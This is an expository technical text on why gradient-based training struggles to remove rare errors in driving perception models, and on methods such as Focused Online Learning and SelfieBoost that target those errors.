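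A second experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is closer to driving. Each input was a set of $k$ small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the correct answer was the parity of the $k$ slopes. One network trained only on the final answer, while another also received the slope of every line. The second network did better after 2,500 training steps than the first did after 20,000, and the gap grew rapidly with $k$. For large $k$, the first network made no progress. A planner that learns only from recorded paths may face a mild form of this problem when the right path depends on several facts at once. Separate labels for pedestrians, signals and lane markings would give it a more direct gradient.

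Some traffic rules resemble parities. A no-entry sign forbids entry, a plate below it may lift the ban on Sundays, and a second plate may restore it during roadworks, so each addition reverses the answer. If the answer is the parity of three unknown features out of 1,000, there are 166 million candidate rules, and the typical signal is about $1/13{,}000$ the size of $g$. Real signs are easier to learn because most no-entry signs have no plates, so the sign is informative by itself.

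But suppose that one image in a million does have an answer of this kind, and that an untrained guess is right half the time. These images cause errors at a rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. A detector can meet a target of $10^{-5}$ without learning the rule, but it misses a target of $10^{-8}$ by a factor of 50. Averaging over all images weakens the training signal by a further factor of a million. Success on ordinary benchmarks is weak evidence that training can handle such cases, since a detector can score well without learning them.

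### Learning from averages alone

Parity might look hard only because its inputs are artificial strings of bits. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, found the same difficulty with smoother ingredients. The input consists of $n$ independent measurements with a normal distribution. The correct answers come, without noise, from a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU or sigmoid units. Gradient descent on the squared or logistic loss then needs a time of at least

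$$n^{c \log m}$$

to reach a small error, for some constant $c$. This is superpolynomial, meaning that if the hidden layer grows with the input, the time grows faster than any fixed power of $n$.

The proof treats gradient descent as a statistical query algorithm, which receives only averages over the whole distribution, each with an error of up to some tolerance $\tau$. A gradient is a list of such averages. Suppose the correct answers come from one of $N$ uncorrelated functions. By the same sum of squares as for parity, fewer than $1/\tau^2$ of them can have a correlation above $\tau$ with any one query. A reply of zero is within the tolerance for all the others, so each query may rule out fewer than $1/\tau^2$ candidates, and the learner needs about $N\tau^2$ queries.

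To get a large $N$, Goel and colleagues choose $\log_2 m$ of the $n$ inputs and give the network one hidden unit for each pattern of plus and minus signs on those inputs. The network adds some of these units and subtracts the others. Each choice of inputs gives a different function, and they prove that these functions are uncorrelated. With 1,000 inputs and 1,024 hidden units, there are $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ such functions. At a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, a learner needs about $2.6 \times 10^{11}$ queries. Training a network with a million parameters uses a million queries per step, so it takes about 260,000 steps. That number of steps is manageable, but each step has to average over about $10^{12}$ examples to reach the tolerance.

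The result for classification is stronger. If the network only sets the probability of each label, any statistical query algorithm needs superpolynomially many queries to do even slightly better than guessing.

The theorem also doesn't cover SGD, because SGD looks at examples individually. Goel and colleagues explain why a general proof for SGD is out of reach. Earlier work shows that SGD can imitate any learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so proving an unconditional limit on SGD would settle the open question of whether P equals NP. This imitation requires a specially designed network, so it gives no reason to expect an ordinary detector to avoid the difficulty.

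The hard networks rely on cancellation between hidden units that all use the same few inputs. Goel and colleagues cite other papers proving that gradient descent does learn one-layer networks when the hidden units respond to sufficiently different directions or when the network only adds their outputs. Road images also differ from independent normal measurements because neighbouring pixels are strongly related. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for all small networks, but it doesn't imply that gradient descent will fail on road images.

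### Missing the best parameters

On other tasks, the gradient is informative and training makes progress, but it can still fail to reach the lowest possible loss. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2024) proves that, for deep ReLU networks with squared loss, the probability that training misses the global minimum of the training loss approaches 1 at least exponentially fast as the network becomes wider or deeper. The proof covers SGD, Adam (a variant that adapts the step size for each parameter) and several other methods, with any step sizes.

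The cause is inactive units. If the random starting parameters make a ReLU unit's input negative for every possible image, the unit's output and gradient are both zero, and it stays inactive throughout training. In a network that takes two measurements between 0 and 1, for example, a unit is inactive if both weights and the constant term start out negative, which happens one time in eight. In a layer of 100 such units, the chance of fewer than three being inactive is below one in 5,000. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen prove that a network with at least three inactive units in its first layer cannot reach the lowest loss if no network of that architecture fits the data exactly.

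The theorem proves only that the gap is above zero, but the part caused by inactive units may be tiny. If 10 of 1,000 units in the first layer are inactive, the network can still do anything that a network with 990 units in that layer can do. The inactive units alone therefore add no more error than the difference in error between the best networks of those two sizes.

The condition on width is also demanding for images. In a layer that reads 1,000 measurements between 0 and 1, with standard normal starting values, the chance that a given unit is inactive on every possible input is below one in $10^{100}$. A layer wide enough to contain three such units would not fit in any computer. (A unit can still be inactive on all the images that actually occur, which is much more likely.)

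Jentzen and Riekert (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, earlier proved a similar result for the expected loss on new data in networks with one hidden layer. They stress that training may still find a local minimum with a loss close to the lowest possible, and cite proofs that it does in some simplified settings. Their result excludes networks that can fit the data exactly, which is the setting where Jentzen and Kröger's theorem guarantees that very wide networks converge, so the two results don't conflict.

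*Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) extends the result about error on new data to every fully connected architecture and many loss functions. For a fixed architecture, it proves only that the probability of missing the optimum is above zero, which the paper calls a rather weak conclusion. The probability approaches 1 for very deep networks.

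Gradient descent can miss the minimum without making any errors. On separable data, for example, it never minimises the logistic loss, yet it can classify every training image correctly. A developer has more reason to worry when the data are not separable, since even a small excess loss could then mean a few errors on rare images. The theorems don't help to determine whether it does, because they are consistent with an excess loss of either $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-30}$.

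### Digits that no algorithm can compute

In 2022, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen proved that for some problems an accurate network exists, but no algorithm can compute one that is accurate beyond a certain number of digits, no matter how much data it uses or how fast the computer is.

A toy problem shows how such a barrier can arise. A program has to choose the shorter of two routes, which have lengths 1 and $1 + a$, and it can read the number $a$ only one digit at a time. If every digit so far is zero, $a$ could still be slightly positive or negative. The correct answer jumps from one route to the other at $a = 0$, so the program cannot determine which to choose, however many zeros it reads.

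The barrier limits how precise an output can be, whereas a safety target limits how often the output is wrong. A pedestrian detector gives the same answer whether the score is 5.00 or 5.01, so it doesn't need the third digit. Precision matters only for scores close to zero, which mostly belong to ambiguous images. A planner that returns a path in metres needs more digits than a detector, but probably not more than three or four.

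Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, construct data for which two networks of the same architecture both have zero loss on all training and test examples. For nearly half the examples, almost any tiny disturbance changes one network's answer, while the other network is stable. Their parameters can be arbitrarily close together, so training that uses only the loss cannot distinguish them.

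The construction places examples exactly on the unstable network's decision boundary and includes no disturbed copies in the data. A real camera adds noise to every image, so some disturbed copies would appear in training and raise the unstable network's loss. Bastounis and colleagues suggest adding disturbed copies deliberately, but warn that checking all possible disturbances can take an overwhelming amount of computing when images have many pixels.

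### Rounding

In real training, rounding can also keep a rare image misclassified forever, as with the parameter that stopped at 8. *Limitations of neural network training due to numerical instability of backpropagation* (Karner, Kazeev and Petersen, 2022) shows that rounding also restricts the shapes that training can produce. In an extreme case from the paper, a network with 8 layers of 65 units has a relative error of 100 per cent when a computer evaluates it with 16 decimal digits.

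Their main theorem concerns more ordinary networks. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, and many proofs that small networks can be extremely accurate depend on the number of pieces growing exponentially with depth. Take the curve $x^2$ between 0 and 1. Joining points on the curve at equal intervals of $x$ with $N$ straight segments gives an error of at most $1/(4N^2)$, so an error of $10^{-8}$ takes 5,000 segments. A deep network can double the number of segments with each layer, so 13 narrow layers could be enough.

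Karner and colleagues prove that gradient descent with rounded arithmetic is unlikely to produce or keep a network with exponentially many pieces along a line. Under their assumptions, the number of pieces grows at most nearly linearly with the number of training steps, linearly with depth, and polynomially with the number of units. This is because an exponential number of pieces requires each unit's constant term to be extremely exact, and rounding disturbs those terms.

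For a developer, this mainly means needing a larger network, since the theorem does not rule out a wide, shallow one that produces the 5,000 segments with about 5,000 units. In the experiments, lower precision reduced the number of pieces, but by less than the theorem might suggest, because the trained networks already had far fewer pieces than the upper limit. Karner and colleagues also cite studies in which moderate rounding did not harm classification accuracy. Those studies don't settle whether 32-bit training is precise enough for a safety target, because a test set of ordinary size could not detect a change of one error in ten million.

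### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes a much broader claim. The paper argues that as AI systems become more capable, society will demand error rates close to zero, and that rates below a threshold of roughly $2^{-m}$ are intractable, where $m$ measures the system's complexity. It presents automated vehicles as an example, but gives no failure rates for them. Its main steps have very different standing:

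| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| No fast method can verify every model as error-free, on standard assumptions | a valid theorem |
| Observing a disaster of probability $p$ takes about $1/p$ natural examples | a standard calculation |
| Safe models have zero volume among all models | a proof that fails |
| What holds for zero error also holds for small errors | a proof that fails |
| Training almost never reaches a safe model | follows only from assumptions that contain it |
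| Safety rules are too long for a network to store | analogy |
| Training for capability works against safety | analogy |

The valid theorem starts from a logical formula with $m$ yes-or-no variables. Yao builds a model that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false, so the model is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all $2^m$ inputs. No fast general method is known for checking this. If all inputs are equally likely, a single bad input gives an error rate of at least $2^{-m}$, so checking any target below $2^{-m}$ means checking that there are no errors. The theorem is about verifying a model rather than training one. It also concerns the worst case, so a particular detector may be easier to check.

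Yao then places a target of $10^{-9}$ in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. The arithmetic shows the opposite, because the threshold $2^{-m}$ shrinks as the number of input bits $m$ grows, and it is already below $10^{-9}$ at $m = 30$. The target is below the threshold only for models with at most 29 input bits, which have at most 537 million possible inputs, so a computer could try them all. A camera image has millions of bits, so the theorem doesn't apply to a target of $10^{-9}$ for a model that takes camera images as input. Calculating the exact error rate of such a model can still be intractable, but a safety target needs only an estimate with high confidence. The number of random tests needed for that estimate depends on the target and not on $m$.

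The argument that safe models have zero volume contradicts itself. It assumes that a model's safety margin changes continuously with its parameters. A model above the required margin must then stay above it after any small enough change, so the safe models around it fill a region with positive volume. Yet the proof relies on the claim that an arbitrarily small change can push the margin below the requirement. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen linear models (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1 per cent. If safe models had zero volume, the sample would almost certainly have contained none.

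Yao extends the claim from zero error to small errors by treating the models that meet a loose target as a subset of those that meet a stricter one. This is backwards, since a model with an error of $10^{-8}$ meets a target of $10^{-7}$ but not one of $10^{-9}$.

The step about training assumes that safe models form a very thin set and that training paths avoid thin sets, which is almost the same as assuming that training won't reach a safe model. Gradient descent also follows the slope of the loss rather than a random direction, so it can reach even a single point. On the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the only minimum is at the origin, and gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 reaches it in one step from anywhere.

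The philosophical argument behind these proofs is what Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write down every rule, yet teaching a rule safely would take examples from every context, which requires already knowing the rule. Learning theory contradicts the claim that examples from every context are needed. In the braking example with whole-metre distances, two of the hundred possible distances were enough to determine the rule exactly. However, the learner had to know that the rule was a single threshold, and developers cannot be that certain about most of what happens on a road.

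The calculation about rare disasters is correct, like the earlier one for people with umbrellas, but it applies only when examples arrive as often as they naturally occur. A developer who can stage a rare situation, simulate it or search for it in recorded driving can collect examples much faster.

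## Can training be directed at rare situations?

Even when a developer collects more examples of rare situations, a model trained on the average loss may still learn them last, because each kind of situation influences training in proportion to its frequency. Several methods give more weight to the cases the model still gets wrong, and they can remove the last training errors far sooner than ordinary SGD. Their guarantees cover training error, and they work best when the labels are nearly perfect.

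### The share of the gradient

Suppose one training image in a million shows a person lying in the road. Write $p$ for this frequency and split the gradient of the average loss into two parts:

$$\nabla L = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{common}} + p\,\nabla L_{\text{rare}}.$$

Early in training, the detector does about equally badly on all images, so the rare ones contribute roughly a share $p$ of the gradient, or one millionth. Their share grows as the detector gets better at classifying the common images, which then contribute less. When typical common images have a score of $z = 10$, each contributes almost nothing, and badly misclassified rare images make up about 2 per cent of the gradient. At $z = 14$, they make up more than half.

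By the time training focuses on rare images, however, the whole gradient is around a millionth of its original size, so a fixed step size hardly moves the parameters. This matters less if rare images share features with common ones, since a detector that recognises legs and heads in standing people may recognise some people lying down without training on any such images.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, prove how long the wait is in a stripped-down problem where all examples of a class are identical and different classes have nothing in common. With very small steps, the loss on a class with frequency $p$ falls in proportion to

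$$\frac{1}{p\,t}$$

after a training time $t$. Leaving constants aside, a class that makes up a tenth of the data reaches a loss of 0.01 after 1,000 steps of size 1, and a class that makes up a millionth of it takes 100 million.

A larger step size doesn't fix this, because the most common class limits how large a stable step can be. Sign descent avoids this limit by using only the sign of each slope and moving every parameter by the same amount. In the same problem, its loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on how common the class is.

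In the earlier example with a million images and one rare case, gradient descent took nearly 100 million steps to raise $w_2$ to about 25. Sign descent with a step of 0.01 takes about 2,500 steps, but each step requires computing the gradient over all million images. If it uses one random image per step instead, it draws the rare image about once in a million steps, and each draw moves $w_2$ by just 0.01, so it needs about 2.5 billion steps.

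### Rare classes in real networks

Kunstner and colleagues studied why the Adam variant beats ordinary SGD by so much on language. They trained a small GPT-2 model to predict the next word and sorted the words by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the groups with the rarest words, while Adam made progress on all ten.

The same thing happened with images once the classes were unbalanced. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, gradient descent and Adam both reduce the training loss to zero. Kunstner and colleagues added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, which made up half of the data. They made the new images by copying digits and putting a barcode in the corner. Gradient descent learned the original ten classes and made almost no progress on the new ones, while Adam improved on both halves. A larger image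 network trained on an unbalanced part of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, showed a similar gap between the two methods.

The gap also appeared when every step used the whole training set, so random sampling was not the cause. Sign descent did about as well as Adam. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped SGD, although this changes the quantity that training minimises. Imbalance alone doesn't always slow gradient descent. If all the examples are nearly unrelated to one another, gradient descent learns each one separately and at the same speed, whatever its class.

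In these experiments, the rare classes together made up a large share of the data, so slow learning on them showed up clearly in the average loss. A developer of driving software may not get this warning. If people lying in the road appear in one image in a million, a detector that misses all of them has only $10^{-6}$ more training error, and its loss curve can look as if training is finished.

### How the length of the tail matters

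Some road situations, such as a car ahead, are many orders of magnitude more common than others, such as a horse on the motorway. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, calculate how such a spread affects training time. They study a linear model that predicts each word from the previous one, with a squared loss and a vocabulary of $d$ words. The $k$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k^a$, where $a \approx 1$ for ordinary text (Zipf's law).

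The case $a = 1$ is the worst for gradient descent, and it is easy to see why. The most common word sets the step size, so a word that is $k$ times rarer takes about $k$ times as many steps to learn. After $t$ steps, gradient descent has learned roughly the $t$ most common words. Under Zipf's law, the words ranked 1 to 10 cover about as much text as those ranked 10 to 100, or 100 to 1,000, so each additional slice of the text takes ten times as many steps as the last. To reduce the excess loss to a share $\epsilon$ of its starting value, gradient descent needs about

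$$t \approx \tfrac12\, d^{\,1-\epsilon}$$

steps. With 32,000 words, it removes half of the excess loss in about 90 steps, but removing 99 per cent takes about 14,400. Sign descent needs a number of steps proportional to $\sqrt d$, which for 99 per cent comes to about 700. These are limiting formulas for very large $d$, though Kunstner and Bach found that they roughly match training on real web text with 32,000 distinct tokens (words or parts of words).

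If rare cases thin out faster, the number of steps gradient descent needs stops depending on $d$, but it can still be very large. For $a = 2$ and very large $d$, gradient descent needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps, which is 10,000 for $\epsilon = 10^{-2}$ and $10^{16}$ for $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. Sign descent loses its advantage because its number of steps still grows with $\sqrt d$. Which method is better for driving therefore depends partly on how quickly road situations thin out, which can't be inferred from text data. The analysis covers only training loss on the full training set, without the sampling noise of SGD.

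### Minority collapse

*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) shows that for some networks even unlimited training would not help with rare classes, so slow learning is not the only obstacle.

The last layer of a classifier holds one list of weights per class, and the network chooses the class whose list best matches the features extracted from the image. Fang and colleagues simplify the rest of the network by treating the features as free variables of limited size. They find the features and weights that minimize the loss when some classes have $R$ times as many examples as the others. As $R$ grows, the weight lists of the rare classes move closer together. Above a certain value of $R$, the lists become identical, which the paper calls minority collapse, and the network gives every rare class the same probability whatever the image shows.

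The exact threshold comes from numerical solutions; Fang and colleagues prove only that the differences between the lists shrink to zero as $R$ grows without limit. Real networks trained on pictures of clothes and of everyday objects also collapsed, in one comparison at almost exactly the predicted ratio. A collapsed network cannot reach zero training error, because it cannot tell one rare class from another.

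The penalty on large parameters that engineers commonly add to the loss causes this collapse. Separating the rare classes would require larger parameters, and the added penalty would outweigh the small improvement in average loss. With a weaker penalty, the collapse can still happen, but only at a higher ratio of common to rare examples.

Collecting more ordinary data can make a model less accurate on rare cases. In one experiment, each rare class kept the same five or six training images while the common classes grew from the same size to a thousand times larger. Accuracy on new images of the rare classes fell, in some cases below 10 per cent.

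Repeating the rare images during training (oversampling) recovered part of the lost accuracy. On the clothing pictures with $R = 1{,}000$, it raised accuracy on the rare classes from 20 to 57 per cent for one network, but only from 5.5 to 8.1 per cent for another. Fang and colleagues tried repeating each rare image 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times. Repeating them 1,000 times, enough to balance the classes completely, never gave the best result on new images.

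If a detector's classes for wheelchairs, pushchairs and mobility scooters collapsed into one, the harm would be limited as long as the vehicle brakes for all three. But some of the networks also put rare classes into common ones, and mistaking a wheelchair for a parked bicycle could do serious harm. The theory doesn't cover rare situations within a common class, such as a pedestrian who is lying down.

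### The curse of rarity

Rare situations also make SGD's gradient estimates noisy. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this is a central obstacle to using deep learning for vehicle safety. They distinguish it from the curse of dimensionality. Even in a large dataset, most of the data contains almost no information about the events that matter.

Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint gives the mathematics. Let $X$ be the gradient from one random scene, and let a share $\rho$ of scenes be critical. Suppose the ordinary scenes push the parameters in random directions that cancel on average, so that only the critical scenes contribute to the true gradient. One can estimate that gradient by averaging $X$ over all scenes, or by replacing $X$ with zero on the ordinary ones. Both estimates are right on average, but if $X$ is typically as large on ordinary scenes as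 on critical ones, the variance of the first is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho}$$

times that of the second.

Suppose each ordinary scene pushes a parameter by $+1$ or $-1$ at random, while one scene in a million is critical and always pushes it by $+1$. The true gradient is the average push, $10^{-6}$. An average over $n$ scenes fluctuates by about $1/\sqrt n$, so it takes $10^{12}$ scenes for the fluctuation to shrink to the size of the gradient. If the developer can identify the ordinary scenes and ignore them, a million scenes are enough, because they contain one critical scene on average.

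The assumptions fit a detector only partly. At the start of training, random parameters make all gradients similar in size, as Liu and Feng point out, but the gradients from ordinary scenes do not yet cancel, because the detector still has a lot to learn from those scenes. Late in training they may cancel, but by then the logistic loss has made them tiny, which removes most of the noise. The curse is probably more serious for a planner trained by reinforcement learning, because its rewards depend on how a drive turns out and can keep varying between drives even in ordinary traffic.

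The remedy that follows from the calculation is to train only on critical scenes, but these are hard to find. Liu and Feng explain that a planner has to learn from near misses in which the vehicle did the right thing as well as from crashes, because crashes alone provide only penalties and no rewards. Even a recording of a crash may be mostly irrelevant until another road user does something dangerous. Liu and Feng also note that most studies of unbalanced image data deal with ratios of about 100 to 1, whereas the ratio in driving can be a million to 1.

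Training on critical scenes alone can also make the planner worse in ordinary traffic. The gradients from ordinary scenes cancel out only near parameters that already handle those scenes well. As training moves the parameters away from that region, the planner can start making mistakes that nothing would correct without ordinary scenes in the training data.

### Average loss against maximal loss

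Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, avoid having to define critical scenes in advance. They treat whatever the model currently gets wrong as critical, and replace the average loss over $m$ training examples with the largest single loss:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(w) = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \ell_i(w), \qquad L_{\max}(w) = \max_i \ell_i(w).$$

If the loss $\ell_i$ is 1 when the model makes a mistake on image $i$ and 0 otherwise, an average loss below one in a thousand still allows nearly 1,000 mistakes in a million images, while a maximum loss below 1 allows none.

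The paper gives an example in which the two aims lead to very different training times. Each input is multiplied by its correct label, $1$ or $-1$, so a linear classifier $w$ is correct when its score is positive. The common input is then $z_1 = (\alpha, 1)$ and the rare one, which has probability $p$, is $z_2 = (\alpha, -2\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is small. The classifier $w = (1, 0)$ gives both a positive score.

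Learning this from data takes few examples. There are four possible labelled examples (two vectors, each with two labels), and the rarest have a probability of $p/2$. The chance that $m$ examples miss any of the four is at most $4e^{-mp/2}$, so

$$m \ge \frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{p}$$

examples are enough, with probability $1-\delta$, for any classifier without training errors to be right on all new data as well. For $p = 10^{-5}$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is 1.2 million.

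SGD takes much longer to find such a classifier. The paper uses the hinge loss, which is zero once an example's score reaches 1 and otherwise grows as the score falls. Each correction then adds a multiple of the example to $w$. After $k$ corrections on the common example and $r$ on the rare one, $w$ is proportional to

$$k z_1 + r z_2 = \big((k+r)\alpha,\; k - 2r\alpha\big).$$

The score of the rare example is positive only if the first number is more than twice the second, which requires

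$$r > k\,\frac{2-\alpha}{5\alpha} \approx \frac{2k}{5\alpha}.$$

The first example SGD draws is almost certainly a common one, so $k$ is at least 1. For $\alpha = 0.01$, undoing that correction takes 40 corrections on the rare example. SGD draws the rare example once in 100,000 steps, so it needs about 4 million steps or more. In general, it needs on the order of $1/(\alpha p)$ steps.

Most of those steps don't help with the rare example. An algorithm could make the 40 corrections almost at once if it kept returning to that example after finding it. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler prove that their algorithm needs only $1/p + 1/\alpha$ steps, up to constants and logarithms. Here that is on the order of $10^5$, compared with $10^7$ for $1/(\alpha p)$.

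### A game between a learner and a sampler

Their algorithm, Focused Online Learning (FOL), comes from a game. A learner chooses the parameters $w$, and a sampler chooses a probability $q_i$ for each training example. The learner tries to make the expected loss small and the sampler tries to make it large. Against any fixed $w$, the sampler's best choice is to put all its probability on the example with the highest loss, so

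$$\min_w \max_q \sum_i q_i\,\ell_i(w) = \min_w L_{\max}(w).$$

The sampler doesn't know all the losses, because computing them would mean running the model on the whole training set at every step. It sees only the loss of the example it has just drawn, like a gambler who learns about a slot machine only by playing it. FOL therefore keeps a weight for every example, starting at 1, and repeats these steps:

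1. Toss a coin. On heads, draw an example uniformly at random, and on tails draw one in proportion to the weights.
2. Give the example to the learner, which updates the model as usual.
3. Multiply the example's weight by $e^{\ell_i/(2m p_i)}$, where $\ell_i$ is its loss before the update and $p_i$ was its overall probability of being drawn.

An example's weight grows when the model gets it wrong, by a factor of at most $e \approx 2.7$ at a time, and otherwise stays the same. Dividing by $p_i$ stops an example from gaining weight merely because the sampler draws it often. The coin toss keeps half of the training on ordinary data, which guards against the forgetting that training only on critical scenes might cause. The weights are stored in a binary tree whose branches hold their sums, so drawing from a million examples takes about 20 steps.

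At the end, FOL randomly picks a few of the models it produced during training and takes a majority vote. The proof assumes a learner with a mistake bound $C$, meaning that its total loss stays below $C$ on any sequence of examples. The perceptron has such a bound, $C = 1/\gamma^2$ for a margin of $\gamma$. Because the learner's total loss is limited, the sampler soon runs out of examples with a persistently high loss. After enough steps, every training example has an average loss below 0.49 across the chosen models. More than half of those models are then right on each example, so the vote makes no training errors.

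Up to logarithms, this takes on the order of

$$m + C \text{ steps, against } m \times C \text{ for SGD.}$$

For SGD, the total is the product of $m$ and $C$, because SGD may need $C$ corrections on a single remaining example and draws that example only once in $m$ steps. With a million images and a margin of 0.1, $C$ is 100, and the totals are on the order of $10^6$ for FOL and $10^8$ for SGD. With a margin of 0.001, they rise to $2 \times 10^6$ and $10^{12}$.

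The constants are large, though. For a million images, the proof as written guarantees success (with 99 per cent confidence) only after about $3 \times 10^{10}$ steps, which is more than SGD would need in the first case and fewer than it would need in the second. A deep network trained by SGD also generally has no mistake bound, so the theorem suggests a method for training a pedestrian detector but doesn't guarantee that it works.

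### When a few rare examples are enough

Removing the last training errors is pointless if the model then fails on new images. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler argue that a developer may need a small error on rare situations separately. They say the usual objection to removing the last errors, that sampling noise outweighs any gain in accuracy beyond a certain point, applies only to the overall error.

Suppose a share $\lambda$ of images shows rare situations, and the error has to stay below $\epsilon$ on both rare and typical images. Applying PAC theory to the rare images alone suggests that training needs about $d/(\lambda\epsilon)$ images in total, where $d$ is the VC dimension. For $d = 1{,}000$, $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-3}$, that is $10^{11}$ images, a million of them rare.

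Typical images may already rule out most classifiers, however. In the paper's example, they teach a face detector to recognise eyes, noses, mouths and skin colour. All that remains is to learn which of these a face must have. Rare images, such as a watermelon with marks that look like eyes, settle this quickly. If every wrong rule fails on at least an eighth of the rare images, a handful of them is enough to expose it. The paper's theorem puts the required number of images, up to constants, at

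$$\frac{d\ln(1/\epsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon} + \frac{d'\ln(1/c) + \ln(1/\delta)}{c\lambda}.$$

Here $d'$ is the VC dimension of the classifiers that already do well on typical images. Each of those classifiers must have an error on the rare images either below $\epsilon$ or above $c$. With $d' = 4$ for the four features, $c = 1/8$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the total is about 17 million images, of which about 170 are rare.

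This is the best argument for training until no errors remain, because the 170 rare images help only if the classifier gets them right, and a classifier with an average error of $10^{-5}$ could get all of them wrong. But the result depends on the gap, which Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler say will not always exist. A network with millions of parameters can probably represent a detector that misses 1 per cent of people lying in the road, another that misses 0.5 per cent, and others with still lower rates. In that case the gap disappears, $c$ falls to $\epsilon$, and most of the saving is lost.

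### An experiment with faces

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler tested FOL on face detection. An existing detector found 32,000 faces in about 30,000 photographs, and they cut 250,000 other rectangles from the same pictures. They trained a network with 710,642 parameters on these images and threw out every image it got wrong, so that at least one network could classify all the rest correctly. They used nine tenths of the remaining 274,000 images for training and the rest for testing.

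Starting from the same random parameters, FOL reached zero training error within 30 passes through the data, while SGD still got 0.13 per cent of the training images wrong after 14,000 passes. At that error rate, one image in 769 is wrong, so SGD draws one about every 12 batches of 64 images. With FOL, each batch contains about 32 on average.

FOL also did better on new images, with an error of 0.14 per cent after 27 passes, compared with 0.35 per cent for SGD after 14,000. On a test set of about 27,000 images, that is roughly 38 mistakes instead of 96. Both error rates would have been higher if the filtering had not also removed the most difficult images from the test set. Although FOL reached zero training error, its test error was still more than a hundred thousand times a target of $10^{-8}$.

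They also tried AdaBoost, an older method that trains a series of classifiers, each concentrating on the mistakes of those before it, and combines them by a weighted vote. It removed all training errors in 20 passes, but it produced a committee of ten networks that takes ten times as long to run as a single network, which may be too slow for a vehicle that has to process ten images a second. FOL's final network had no training errors on its own, so in practice FOL did not need a vote.

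### SelfieBoost

Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *SelfieBoost*, describes a related method that improves a single network in rounds and comes with a simple bound. As before, $z_i \le 0$ means that the network gets training image $i$ wrong. Each round goes as follows:

1. Give every training image a weight $D_i$ proportional to $e^{-z_i}$, with the weights adding up to 1. Images with low scores get the most.
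2. Draw a sample of images according to these weights and use SGD to train a new version of the network on them. The aim is to raise their scores while keeping the outputs close to those of the old network.
3. Let $u_i$ be the amount by which the score of image $i$ has fallen, which is negative if the score has risen. Accept the new network if no score has changed by more than 1 and
$$\sum_i D_i\,(u_i + u_i^2) < -\rho.$$
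4. If the network fails this test, train for longer or use a larger network, and stop if nothing works.

The number $\rho$ is the progress required in each round. The squared term penalises large changes, so that improving performance on the hard images does not worsen it on the easy ones.

To prove the bound, consider the sum $S = \sum_i e^{-z_i}$ over all $m$ training images. A successful round multiplies it by $\sum_i D_i e^{u_i}$. Since $e^u \le 1 + u + u^2$ whenever $u \le 1$, this factor is at most

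$$1 + \sum_i D_i\,(u_i + u_i^2) < 1 - \rho \le e^{-\rho}.$$

If all scores start at zero, $S$ starts at $m$, and after $T$ successful rounds it is at most $m e^{-\rho T}$. Every mistake contributes at least 1 to $S$, so there are at most $m e^{-\rho T}$ mistakes, and

$$\text{training error} \le e^{-\rho T}.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the bound reaches $10^{-6}$ after 138.2 rounds and $10^{-9}$ after 207.2, which means 139 and 208 whole rounds.

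The test above uses $u_i^2$ where the published one uses $\tfrac12 u_i^2$. The published proof relies on an inequality that can fail when some scores fall. Suppose images with a tenth of the weight lose 1 point each, and the rest gain 0.3. The published test gives $-0.0795$, so $\ln S$ should drop by at least 0.0795, but it drops by only 0.063. The effect is small. With the published test and $\rho = 0.1$, the guaranteed drop is about 0.086 per round, and the two counts rise to 162 and 242.

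The bound gives an error of one in a billion after a few hundred rounds, but it applies only to training error, which is a whole number of mistakes divided by $m$. With a million images, the network has no training errors left after 139 rounds, so the next 69 rounds cannot reduce training error further. A nonzero training error of $10^{-9}$ is possible only with at least a billion training images. The true error still depends on the number and variety of images.

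SGD also has to succeed in every round. Shalev-Shwartz shows that a suitable network exists if some network $f^*$ outputs exactly the right answer, $+1$ or $-1$, for every training image. With the corrected test, adding half of $f^*$ to the current network raises every score by 0.5 and gives $-0.5 + 0.25 = -0.25$, which is below $-0.1$. But finding $f^*$ is the original problem, and on a 30-bit parity SGD would presumably fail in the first round. Each round also enlarges the network by the size of $f^*$. Shalev-Shwartz expects that a network that starts large won't need to grow, but the paper reports no experiments.

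### Wrong labels attract the most weight

Methods that concentrate on mistakes also concentrate on mislabelled images. If a labeller has marked an empty road as "pedestrian", a good detector's output will contradict the label every time, and the sampler will keep selecting that image. In FOL, an image whose label never matches the model's output has, after about 28 passes, as much weight as all the others combined in a set of a million.

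SelfieBoost is even more sensitive to mislabelled images. It weights each image in proportion to $e^{-z}$, where $z$ is the image's score. If a million images have a score of 5 and one mislabelled image has a score of $-10$, the mislabelled image gets 77 per cent of the total weight. The ordinary logistic loss is much less sensitive, because no image's weight in the gradient can exceed 1.

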